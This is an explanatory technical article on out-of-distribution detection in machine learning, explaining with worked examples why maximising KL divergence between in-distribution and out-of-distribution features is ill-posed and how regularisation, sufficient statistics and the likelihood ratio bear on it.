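# Why maximising a divergence between in-distribution and out-of-distribution features is ill-posed, and how it is regularised

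## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by separating feature distributions

Out-of-distribution detection decides whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A classifier needs this check because it can only return labels it already has. A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label an airplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. The detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the airplane so that a person or a fallback system can handle it.

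Many detectors use the network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Some methods design a new feature by searching for a function of the network's activations whose distributions on ID and OOD data are as far apart as possible. This separation is commonly measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but the problem of maximising it may have no solution, or many.

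### Scores, thresholds and two metrics

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up. A trained network is split into a feature extractor, which maps an input to a vector at the penultimate layer, and a final layer, which maps that vector to one number per class (a logit). The detector computes a single score from the features or the logits and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest of the class probabilities computed from the logits. A feature-based alternative uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the feature vector lies from the nearest class average, in units set by the spread of the in-distribution (ID) features. Here, a high score means that the input looks familiar, so the detector accepts inputs at or above the threshold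 as ID and flags the rest.

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so researchers mostly report two metrics that don't require choosing a threshold for a particular application. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses both metrics in this sense.

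Suppose a detector scores 20 ID photographs and 10 OOD photographs. Of the ID photographs, one scores 3, one scores 5 and the other eighteen score 9. Of the OOD photographs, six score 2, two score 4 and two score 7. A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID photographs, which is 95%, and the two OOD photographs that scored 7. FPR95 is therefore 2 out of 10, or 20%. AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs in which the ID photograph scores higher. The ID photograph with score 3 scores higher in 6 of its 10 pairs, the one with score 5 in 8, and the other eighteen in all 180 of theirs. The total is 194 of 200 pairs, so the detector has an AUROC of 97% even though it accepts a fifth of the OOD photographs at the 95% threshold.

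The definition of FPR95 varies between papers, depending on which class counts as positive. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) treats the shifted inputs as the positives, so the threshold must catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags by mistake. In the example, the detector must catch all ten OOD photographs, and it then also flags the ID photographs with scores 3 and 5. Its FPR95 is now 10% instead of 20%, but its AUROC is the same under both definitions.

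Real overlaps can be far worse. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The training task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the dogs' features overlapped with the cats'.

### Semantic and covariate shift

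Inputs can be unfamiliar in different ways. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the distribution of labels given the input, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes absent from training. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a cartoon of a dog or a very noisy photograph of one is a covariate shift, and the airplane is a semantic shift. Benchmarks often also divide their test sets into near-OOD sets, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which clearly differ from it.

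Researchers disagree over whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted inputs as ID because the classifier should still label them correctly. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should flag them too, because a change of style or a corrupted image can also make a network's output unreliable. The choice determines which examples are labelled OOD, and therefore which two distributions training separates. For example, a feature that responds to image noise is useful if noisy images count as OOD, but causes false alarms if they count as ID.

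### Notation

Let X be the input, and let Y be 0 if X is ID and 1 if it is OOD. Y is not the class label, such as "cat". The network computes a feature Z from X, and the designer chooses a feature map that turns Z into a new feature Z̃ for detection. This map may be deterministic, such as one that clips every activation above some value, or random.

Mondal and colleagues cover both cases by drawing z̃ from a conditional density p(z̃ | z), where z is the network feature. In the version they compute, Z̃ equals μ(Z) plus Gaussian noise, where μ is a function and the size of the noise may depend on Z. As the noise shrinks to zero, the map becomes μ.

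The four variables form a chain, Y → X → Z → Z̃, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. In particular, the feature map cannot use Y, which nobody knows at deployment. The same p(z̃ | z) therefore applies to ID and OOD inputs alike, and the new feature has the distributions

p(z̃ | y) = ∫ p(z̃ | z) p(z | y) dz, for y = 0 and y = 1.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

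All logarithms below are natural, so the unit of information is the nat.

Entropy measures uncertainty. A variable that takes its i-th value with probability pᵢ has entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If ID and OOD inputs are equally likely, H(Y) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the maximum for a two-valued variable. If 90% of inputs are ID, H(Y) falls to 0.325 nats. For a continuous variable, an integral replaces the sum, and the result, called differential entropy, can be negative.

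KL divergence compares two distributions p and q of the same variable:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

again with an integral in the continuous case. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the values come from p. It equals zero when the distributions are the same, is positive otherwise, and has no upper limit. Take a feature with only two values, high and low. On ID data it is high with probability 0.9 and low with probability 0.1; on OOD data each value has probability 0.5. Then

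KL(ID ‖ OOD) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats,

KL(OOD ‖ ID) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511 nats.

The two directions differ because each averages over different data. KL(OOD ‖ ID) is larger here because half of OOD inputs produce the value low, which is rare among ID inputs. The sum of the two directions, 0.879 nats, does not depend on which distribution comes first.

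Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(Z̃; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z̃), where H(Y | Z̃) is the average entropy of Y that remains once Z̃ is known. For the same two-valued feature, if ID and OOD inputs are equally likely, H(Y) is 0.693 nats. When the feature is low, the input is OOD with probability 5/6, and 0.451 nats of uncertainty remain. When it is high, the input is OOD with probability 5/14, and 0.652 nats remain. The feature is low 30% of the time and high 70%, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.591 nats. The feature therefore carries 0.693 − 0.591 = 0.102 nats of information about Y. Mutual information can never exceed H(Y), however far apart the two feature distributions are.

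### The separation objective

The separation objective is to choose the feature map p(z̃ | z) that makes the sum of the two divergences as large as possible:

D = KL(p(z̃ | 1) ‖ p(z̃ | 0)) + KL(p(z̃ | 0) ‖ p(z̃ | 1)).

Earlier optimisation methods pushed apart only the means of the two distributions, whereas D also measures differences in their spread and shape. In *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi combined a KL separation term with an information bottleneck, which compresses the feature while keeping its information about Y. They did so because maximising KL divergence without constraints is ill-posed, as Mondal and colleagues explain in the 2026 extension. A designer can choose features that lie arbitrarily far apart, and can also reduce Z to a few well-separated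 dimensions that lack information needed to characterise OOD data.

The formula for D contains the OOD distribution, which is unknown. One remedy is to collect auxiliary outliers, examples that stand in for future OOD data. Mondal and colleagues tuned their detector for ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using images of pure Gaussian noise as outliers in one benchmark and 1,763 real photographs from another collection in a second. Methods without a feature divergence can also use auxiliary outliers. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes fine-tuning a whole network on an "uncertainty dataset" of unlabelled outliers, with a penalty that pushes the network towards equal probability for every class on those inputs.

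The other remedy is to assume a density. Mondal and colleagues take the ID feature to be Gaussian and try three distributions for the OOD feature: a Gaussian with a different mean; a Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails allow more extreme values; and a variant of the inverse Gaussian that puts most of its weight where ID features are rare. They also combine the two remedies, using the assumed densities to find a family of plausible feature maps and then using outliers to pick one.

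Either way, the designer separates ID data from a guess at what OOD data looks like, and a guess that works for one kind of OOD data can work badly for another. Li and colleagues measured this on four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. They computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the ID and OOD features together, and kept the number of components that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the 32 components that improved detection of one OOD collection worsened detection of two others.

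The objective can be applied with the network frozen or used to train the whole encoder, the part of the network that produces Z. With a frozen network, p(z | 0) and p(z | 1) stay fixed and only the step from Z to Z̃ varies. Mondal and colleagues use a frozen network. At deployment, their system computes z, applies the same function to each component, passes the result through the frozen final layer, and compares a score based on the logits with a threshold. Freezing limits detection because no processing of Z can add information about Y that Z lacks. If the dogs in the experiment by Li and colleagues have the same features as cats, no feature map can distinguish them. Training the encoder removes that limit because Z itself can change, but it also allows many more ways to increase D, useful or not.

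### Hadamard's three conditions

"Ill-posed" is a technical term that goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, traces its history: in 1902 Hadamard required that a problem have a solution and that the solution be unique, in later work he stressed that it should depend continuously on the data, and Richard Courant was the first to state the three requirements together. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, give them in the form now usual for inverse problems, in which one tries to recover an unknown quantity from measurements:

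1. Existence: the problem has a solution for all data.
2. Uniqueness: it has only one.
3. Stability: the solution changes continuously with the data.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. Existence can fail when noise produces a measurement that no true object could have produced. Uniqueness fails in some forms of X-ray imaging, where the detector records only the intensity of the scattered wave, so an object and a shifted copy of it give the same record. Bednarski and Roith illustrate instability with differentiation. Suppose a smooth curve gains a ripple of height 0.01 that repeats 100 times between 0 and 1. The curve hardly changes, but its slope changes by as much as 0.01 × 2π × 100 ≈ 6.3, and faster ripples of the same height change the slope by more, without limit.

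For the separation objective, the data are the ID and OOD distributions of Z, or samples from them, and the solution is the feature map. Existence means that some feature map attains a finite maximum of D. Uniqueness means that only one does. Stability means that a slightly different sample of ID and OOD inputs gives nearly the same map. Regularisation replaces an ill-posed problem with a nearby well-posed one, usually by adding an assumption about the solution, such as a bound on its size or smoothness.

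Hadamard's conditions require a problem to have exactly one solution and that solution to be stable, but they don't rule out the loss of information that worries Mondal and colleagues. The solution can still discard information the detector needs, so a constraint that makes the maximum finite and unique may not prevent this loss.

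## Why the maximum is infinite, unreachable or not unique

When KL divergence measures the separation, no feature map can make D for the new feature Z̃ larger than D for the network feature Z. Features therefore "can be separated arbitrarily far", as Mondal and colleagues warn, only in special cases. The problem is still ill-posed, but the reason depends on the data and the allowed maps. D may be infinite, it may have an upper limit that no map reaches, or many different maps may reach the maximum. A tiny change in the data can also make a completely different map the best one.

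### The data-processing inequality

The limit on D follows from the data-processing inequality. As Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, explain it, transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions. For KL divergence the proof takes a few lines. The joint density of Z and Z̃ factors in two ways:

p(z, z̃ | y) = p(z | y) p(z̃ | z) = p(z̃ | y) p(z | z̃, y).

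Take the log-ratio of the OOD joint density to the ID joint density, and average it over OOD data. In the first factorisation, p(z̃ | z) is the same for ID and OOD data, so it cancels and leaves KL(p(z | 1) ‖ p(z | 0)). In the second, the logarithm of the product splits into a sum, and the average is

KL(p(z̃ | 1) ‖ p(z̃ | 0)) + E[KL(p(z | z̃, 1) ‖ p(z | z̃, 0))],

where E averages over the values of z̃ on OOD data. The two results are equal because they describe the same joint density. The term inside E is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and therefore

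KL(p(z̃ | 1) ‖ p(z̃ | 0)) ≤ KL(p(z | 1) ‖ p(z | 0)).

The same argument with ID and OOD swapped gives the inequality in the other direction. Adding the two inequalities gives D(Z̃) ≤ D(Z), where D(Z) is the sum of the divergences in both directions for the network feature Z. The proof requires only that the same feature map is applied to ID and OOD inputs, so it holds for random maps as well as deterministic ones, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) also states. The network computes Z from the input X, so the same argument gives D(Z) ≤ D(X).

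The two-valued feature from the previous section illustrates the inequality. It was high for 90% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, and D was 0.879 nats. Suppose a random feature map flips its value one time in ten. The new feature is high for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of ID inputs and still for 50% of OOD inputs, so D falls to 0.485 nats. No map applied to this feature can raise D above 0.879 nats.

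The unchanged feature, Z̃ = Z, therefore already reaches the ceiling. With a frozen network, the separation objective alone doesn't justify clipping, pruning or rescaling the features, since these operations can at best leave D unchanged. But the objective doesn't include the score computed afterwards, such as the maximum softmax probability. The operations can still improve a real detector because this score rarely uses all the separation in Z.

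### Infinite values

KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if the distribution p sometimes produces values that the distribution q never produces, because the log-ratio is infinite on those values and so is its average. The definition in the paper by Gerchinovitz and colleagues sets KL to +∞ unless every event with probability zero under q also has probability zero under p.

The support of a distribution is roughly the set of values it can produce. *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) uses the share of one distribution's mass that lies inside the support of the other. KL divergence is infinite whenever that share is below 1, even if it is 0.999999.

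Suppose a detector uses the average brightness of a photograph. Brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID photographs and between s and 1 + s for OOD photographs. For any shift s above zero, some OOD photographs are brighter than every ID photograph, and some ID photographs are darker than every OOD photograph, so both directions of KL are infinite. If the detector flags bright photographs as OOD, its AUROC is 51% at s = 0.01, 87.5% at s = 0.5 and 100% at s = 2. D is infinite in all three cases, although detection ranges from near chance to perfect.

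The same problem arises when comparing feature maps for one pair of distributions. When s = 0.01, brightness exceeds 1 for 1% of OOD photographs and never for ID ones. D is therefore infinite for the brightness itself, for a feature that records only whether brightness exceeds 1, and for every invertible function of the whole photograph. Maximising D gives a designer no reason to prefer any of these features to the others.

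Whether real images behave like this is disputed. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) studies the question for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The paper considers two distributions that each lie on a manifold, a smooth curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the manifolds don't run along each other where they meet, and neither distribution puts positive probability on a lower-dimensional part of its manifold, then KL is infinite in both directions. This is true however close the manifolds are, so two parallel line segments in a plane have infinite KL whether they are a metre or a micrometre apart. The paper also proves that after a small random displacement, two such manifolds will,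 with probability 1, not run along each other where they meet.

To support this, they trained a GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the training data), froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero in each case, even after 25 epochs, when the generated images looked very good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 training steps. Misaligned manifolds would allow perfect classification, but classifying samples perfectly doesn't prove that the KL divergence is infinite, because overlapping distributions can also be very easy to separate.

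Arjovsky and Bottou were trying to minimise the divergence, but gradient descent could not reduce it when it was infinite. If the goal is to maximise the divergence instead, an infinite value means the objective is already at its maximum before training starts.

*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) disputes the premise about natural data, arguing that real images probably lie close to a low-dimensional manifold rather than exactly on it, and that no image is strictly impossible. If so, the KL divergence between two collections of natural images can be finite, but its size may depend more on small amounts of camera noise than on the content of the pictures. Suppose the two parallel segments are 0.1 apart and every point has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. The KL divergence is then 0.1²/(2 × 0.01²) = 50 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it is 5,000 nats.

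Generated images are a harder case, because a generator's outputs can be confined to a manifold. One GAN described in the 2020 paper turns 512 random numbers into an image with roughly 3 million values, so nearly all images lie outside its range. The KL divergence from natural images to generated ones is then infinite, even if natural images have positive density everywhere. This matters for detection because some benchmarks use generated images as OOD data. For example, Mondal and colleagues tested their detector on images from BigGAN and Stable Diffusion.

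However, a low-dimensional network output does not by itself make D infinite. A detector passes both ID and OOD inputs through the same encoder, so their features lie in the same set of possible outputs, whereas a GAN passes only the generated images through its generator. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the features, D(Z), can be infinite only if the divergence between the inputs, D(X), is already infinite.

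KL divergence can also be infinite when two distributions have the same support. A Cauchy distribution and a Gaussian both have positive density everywhere, but the Cauchy distribution produces extreme values so often that its KL divergence from the Gaussian is infinite. Assuming a heavy-tailed density for OOD features can therefore make the objective infinite.

### A ceiling that no map reaches

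When D(Z) is finite, the objective has a ceiling, but there may be no feature map that attains it. Mondal and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional Gaussian example that shows this. Let Z be Gaussian with mean 0 on ID data and mean 1 on OOD data, and let its standard deviation be 1 in both cases. The new feature is

Z̃ = WZ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the designer chooses the number W. The means of Z̃ are 0 and W, and its variance is W² + 1 on both kinds of data. For two Gaussians with equal variance, KL is the squared gap between the means divided by twice the variance, so

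KL = W² / (2(1 + W²)).

The two directions are equal, and D is twice this value. As W grows, the added noise becomes smaller relative to WZ, and KL approaches 0.5 nats, the KL divergence of the original feature Z. Some noise always remains, so KL stays below 0.5 for every finite W. Increasing W therefore always increases KL, and no best W exists. Mondal and colleagues note this too; their full objective has a finite optimum because the information bottleneck penalises large W.

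In the table's second case, Z is exactly 0 on ID data and exactly 1 on OOD data. D(Z) is then infinite, and the KL divergence of Z̃ is W²/2.

| W | Gap between means | KL if Z has standard deviation 1 | KL if Z has no spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.495 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.49995 | 5,000 |

In the last column, the warning about arbitrary separation is literally true. The feature map can make KL as large as the designer likes, because the network feature already separates in-distribution and out-of-distribution data perfectly and only the added noise keeps KL finite. In the second-to-last column, KL has a limit but W does not. The same optimiser would increase W forever in both columns.

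In practice, the final value of W depends on the step size and the stopping rule. The slope of KL with respect to W is W/(1 + W²)², which is 0.25 at W = 1 and about 0.001 at W = 10. Under plain gradient ascent with small steps, W eventually grows like the fourth root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes about 16 times as many steps in total. W can therefore seem to have converged when it is still growing.

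Removing the noise restores a maximum, but not a unique one. With Z̃ = WZ, KL is exactly 0.5 for every non-zero W, so every non-zero W is a solution. Mondal and colleagues optimise over conditional densities p(z̃ | z), which excludes deterministic maps like this one, because a deterministic map puts all its probability on a single value and has no density. The maps they allow can be arbitrarily close to deterministic, but never fully deterministic.

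Even without noise, the maximum can be unreachable if features may take only finitely many values. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the KL divergence between two distributions is the least upper bound of the values obtained by sorting the data into finitely many bins. For the same two Gaussians without added noise, a single cut at 0.5 gives KL = 0.309 nats, and four bins, with cuts at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, give 0.435 nats. More bins can bring KL as close to 0.5 nats as desired, but any finite number of bins merges some values with different ratios of OOD to ID density, which keeps KL below 0.5 nats.

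### Many equally good maps

An invertible map f leaves KL unchanged. By the data-processing inequality, going from Z to f(Z) cannot raise KL, and neither can going back from f(Z) to Z, so the two values must be equal. Verdú proves the stronger result that an invertible map leaves the log-likelihood ratio, ln(p(z | 1)/p(z | 0)), unchanged at every point. For example, if a smooth map of one variable stretches a region by a factor of 10, it divides both densities there by 10, so their ratio stays the same.

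This gives the separation objective a huge number of solutions. In the Gaussian example, Z, 10Z, Z³ and e^Z all have a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. So does 0.001 × tanh(Z), whose values all lie between −0.001 and 0.001. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't mean that ID and OOD features are far apart in feature space. An invertible encoder can move the two groups closer together without changing the objective.

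Some maps that aren't invertible also reach the maximum. Suppose Z has mean 0 on both ID and OOD data, but its standard deviation is 1 on ID data and 2 on OOD data. The sign of Z doesn't help distinguish ID from OOD inputs, because the density ratio is the same at z and −z. Discarding the sign therefore leaves D unchanged, at 1.125 nats for both Z and |Z|.

The absolute value is a sufficient statistic here, meaning that it keeps all the information in Z about whether an input is ID or OOD. The data-processing inequality becomes an equality when the leftover term in its proof is zero. This happens when z̃ is sufficient, so that once z̃ is known, the remaining details of z have the same distribution on ID and OOD data. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) credits Kullback and Leibler with proving that sufficient statistics preserve KL and that, when KL is finite,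 only sufficient statistics do. So when KL is finite and the designer may use any deterministic map, the solutions of the separation objective are exactly the sufficient statistics.

When the KL is infinite, a feature can reach the maximum without being sufficient. For example, the feature that records only whether a photograph's brightness exceeds 1 has infinite KL, as does the brightness itself. This feature isn't sufficient because it doesn't distinguish between photographs with brightness below 1, and so loses the information that no OOD photograph is darker than 0.01.

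Having many solutions matters because two feature maps with the same D can give a good detector and a bad one, even if they carry the same information. The choice between them would not matter if the detector computed the likelihood ratio, which is the same for all invertible versions of a feature, but most detectors do not. In the system of Mondal and colleagues, the new feature goes through the network's final layer, whose weights come from training on the original Z. Replacing every component by its exponential, or by 0.001 times its tanh, would produce very different logits, and hence different scores and errors.

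### Instability

The separation objective fails Hadamard's stability condition even when the designer has just two maps to choose from.

Suppose the network produces two independent features, A and B, and the designer can keep only one. On ID data, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On OOD data, B is still spread evenly, but A tends to be high, with density 2a at the value a. The KL divergences for A in the two directions are 0.193 and 0.307 nats, so D, their sum, is 0.5. For B, D is zero. The designer keeps A, and a detector that flags high values of A has an AUROC of 66.7%.

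If one OOD input in a million changes so that its value of B is 2, which never occurs in ID data, D for B jumps from zero to infinity, while D for A is still 0.5. The designer then switches from A, which is moderately useful, to B. A detector that flags high values of B has an AUROC of 50.00005%, which is practically no better than chance.

A value that is possible but very unlikely can also cause the jump. Suppose B is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on both ID and OOD data, and one OOD input in a million is then replaced with a draw from a Gaussian centred at 2,000. The KL divergence from OOD to ID rises from zero to about 2 nats, or to about 200 nats if the centre is at 20,000. An outlier this extreme is unlikely in a well-behaved feature, but a faulty file or a numerical error could produce one. Sampling error adds further instability, because a rare outlier may appear in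 one sample and not in the next.

Van Erven and Harremoës state the general rule behind these examples. KL divergence is lower semi-continuous, which means that a small change in the distributions can raise it sharply but cannot sharply lower a finite value. This makes KL a poor objective to maximise, because maximisation favours features on which a small part of the data produces a large increase. They also show that KL is the Rényi divergence of order 1, and that Rényi divergences of order strictly between 0 and 1 respond continuously to small shifts of probability. At order 1/2, A scores 0.118 nats and B, with its one outlier in a million, scores only 0.000001, so the designer would keep A.

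### Distances and approximations without a ceiling

The distance between the means of the ID and OOD features has no ceiling. In the Gaussian example it equals W, so multiplying a feature by 100 multiplies its separation by 100, though the feature says no more about whether an input is OOD than it did before. KL avoids this because it measures the gap between means relative to the spread. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the formula for Gaussians in n dimensions:

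KL(N₁ ‖ N₂) = ½ [ln(|Σ₂| / |Σ₁|) + Tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) − n + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁)],

where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices. Multiplying the feature by W multiplies the gap between means by W and both covariance matrices by W². The factors cancel in every term.

"Separated arbitrarily far" therefore accurately describes methods that maximise the gap between means. Mondal and colleagues discuss two such methods, both of which add a penalty. One penalises the average squared distance between the new feature and the original, and the other applies its penalty point by point.

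The ceiling on KL also applies only to the true divergence, and an approximation can exceed it. Suppose a designer fits one Gaussian to the ID features and another to the OOD features, then puts the fitted means and variances into the formula above. For Z this gives the correct value, 0.5 nats. For e^Z the true value is still 0.5, but the features are no longer Gaussian. Their means are 1.65 and 4.48, their variances are 4.67 and 34.5, and the formula gives 3.05 nats for KL(OOD ‖ ID). For e^(2Z) it gives 25.2. An optimiser can raise this approximation without limit by choosing ever steeper exponentials, even though the true divergence doesn't change.

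Treating the components of a feature vector as independent can also overstate the divergence. If the components are independent on both ID and OOD data, the KL divergence of the whole vector is the sum of the components' divergences. For 512 independent components, each with the Gaussian distributions from the example, this sum is 256 nats. If all 512 are copies of one component, the true divergence is only 0.5 nats, but the sum is still 256. Mondal and colleagues assume independence to keep the computation feasible. Their frozen network has a fixed number of components, so the optimiser cannot add copies, but correlated components can still inflate the total. An encoder trained to maximise the same sum could increase it by making its components copies of each other.

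### Frozen features and trained encoders

With a frozen network, D(Z) depends only on the data and the network. It is infinite only if the features preserve a difference that makes KL infinite, which they may not. For instance, an image network whose features don't depend on brightness might map two sets of photographs with different supports to overlapping features. If D(Z) is finite, no feature map can produce unlimited separation. Whether a maximum exists then depends on which maps are permitted. Unrestricted deterministic maps include Z̃ = Z, which attains the maximum, while maps with a fixed amount of added noise may only approach it. Where a maximum exists, several equivalent maps attain it unless the designer restricts the choice enough to leave only one. The maximisation can also be unstable, because a few unusual OOD inputs can dominate D(Z̃) whether or not the network is frozen.

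Training the encoder raises the upper limit on the divergence from D(Z) to D(X), which is at least as high and often much higher. If ID and OOD inputs have different supports, an encoder can make the divergence infinite by keeping almost any trace of the difference. Suppose the input has two parts. The first has the two Gaussian distributions of the earlier example, and the second is always 0 on ID data and always 1 on OOD data, like a watermark found in only one collection. An encoder that outputs only the first part has D = 1 nat. Adding a second output equal to a billionth of the watermark makes D infinite, and D stays infinite as that weight increases from a billionth to 1. With a fixed amount of Gaussian noise on each output, D would be finite but would grow with the square of the weight on the watermark, so training would increase that weight without limit.

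## How separation can rise while information is lost

The separation objective compares ID data with a single OOD distribution, which the designer gets from auxiliary outliers or an assumed density. A feature can keep all the KL divergence between those two distributions and still lose the information needed to recognise other OOD inputs. The divergence is then at its maximum, yet the detector may do no better than chance after deployment.

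### What a feature must keep

Kullback and Leibler proved in 1951 that, when KL is finite, the features that keep all of it are exactly the sufficient statistics. Any other feature loses an amount equal to the leftover term in the proof of the data-processing inequality. The condition for losing nothing is that the likelihood ratio, p(z | 1)/p(z | 0), is a function of the feature (*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, 2026). A feature can therefore merge two values of z without loss only if the ratio is the same at both. *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields* (Ghurye, 1968) extended the 1951 results to a more general setting.

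A blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), works through an example from the end of the 1951 paper, in which each observation falls into one of four categories. Treated as a detection problem, ID inputs fall into each category with probability 0.25, and OOD inputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The likelihood ratios are then 2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A feature that merges categories gives these values of D:

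| Groups the feature distinguishes | D (nats) |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.457 |
| {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | 0.457 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.416 |
| {1}, {2, 3, 4} | 0.275 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 0.041 |

Merging categories 3 and 4 does not reduce D because their ratios are equal. With only two groups, the best split puts the two high ratios in one group and the two low ratios in the other. Putting a high and a low ratio in each group removes 91% of D.

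*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* notes that, for some other divergences, a feature can keep the full value without being sufficient. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the earlier Gaussian pair with means 0 and 1, this distance is 0.383, and a feature that records only whether Z exceeds 0.5 keeps all of it. The same feature keeps only 0.309 of the 0.5 nats of KL.

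### The likelihood ratio as the best detector

Every sufficient feature determines the likelihood ratio, and the ratio is itself sufficient. The ratio is therefore the smallest sufficient feature, meaning that it merges as many values of z as possible without loss. Even if Z has 512 components, the ratio is a single number that preserves the full KL divergence.

The likelihood ratio is also the best possible score against the OOD distribution that defines it, in that no other score has a higher AUROC or a lower FPR95. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that among all detectors with the same false-alarm rate on ID inputs, one that thresholds the likelihood ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs. Liese's *φ-Divergences, Sufficiency, Bayes Sufficiency, and Deficiency* gives a version of the argument based on weighted errors. Suppose a false alarm has weight a and a missed OOD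 input has weight b. At each point z, flagging the input adds a × p(z | 0) to the expected weighted error, and accepting it adds b × p(z | 1). The detector with the lowest total error picks the smaller of the two at every point, so it flags z when the likelihood ratio exceeds a/b. Another detector with the same false-alarm rate that missed fewer OOD inputs would have a lower total error, which is impossible.

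D itself is a weighted total of reductions in error. Let π be the share of inputs that are ID, and let B(π) be the amount by which the best detector lowers the probability of error compared with always giving the more common answer. For the two-valued feature from the first section, with π = 0.5, the error falls from 50% to 30%, so B(0.5) = 0.2. Liese expresses a broad class of divergences as integrals of B(π), and for D the formula becomes

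D = ∫ B(π) / (π²(1 − π)²) dπ, for π from 0 to 1.

A large D therefore reflects good detection, but only of the OOD distribution used in training, because no other OOD distribution appears in the integral.

### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the network feature Z has two coordinates, which are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1 for both ID data and outliers. ID data is centred at (0, 0), the training outliers at (10, 0), and the outliers that arrive after deployment at (0, 5). The KL divergence between any two of these distributions is half the squared distance between their centres, and is the same in both directions. The table compares four features the designer might keep.

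| Feature | KL, training outliers (nats) | KL, later outliers (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 50 | 12.5 |
| First coordinate | 50 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 12.5 |
| (First + second) / √2 | 25 | 6.25 |

The first coordinate keeps all 50 nats of divergence between ID inputs and the training outliers, but none of the 12.5 nats between ID inputs and the later outliers. D, the sum of the divergences in both directions, is 100 nats with or without the second coordinate, so maximising D does not favour keeping it. On the training outliers, a detector that flags high values of the first coordinate misranks fewer than one in a trillion pairs of ID and outlier inputs. On the later outliers, its AUROC is 50%, and it accepts 95% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

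If the feature must be a single number, the objective is higher for the one that loses the information. Moving from the diagonal feature in the last row to the first coordinate raises D from 50 to 100 nats. The AUROC rises from 99.99997% to practically 100% on the training outliers but falls from 99.4% to 50% on the later outliers.

Even when the features keep both coordinates, detection can fail if the score ignores one of them. The log-likelihood ratio for the training outliers is 10z₁ − 50, where z₁ is the first coordinate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the best possible score for detecting the training outliers, but its distribution on the later outliers is the same as on ID data. A score that measures the distance from the ID mean in both dimensions accepts only about 0.4% of the later outliers at the 95% threshold, because it doesn't depend on where the training outliers were.

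Mondal and colleagues warn about this loss of information. The first coordinate is a sufficient statistic for Y when the training outliers define OOD, but carries no information about Y when the later outliers do. Their own system is less exposed to this loss because it applies one function to every component, so it can't drop one coordinate and keep another, though it can still flatten the same range of values in all of them.

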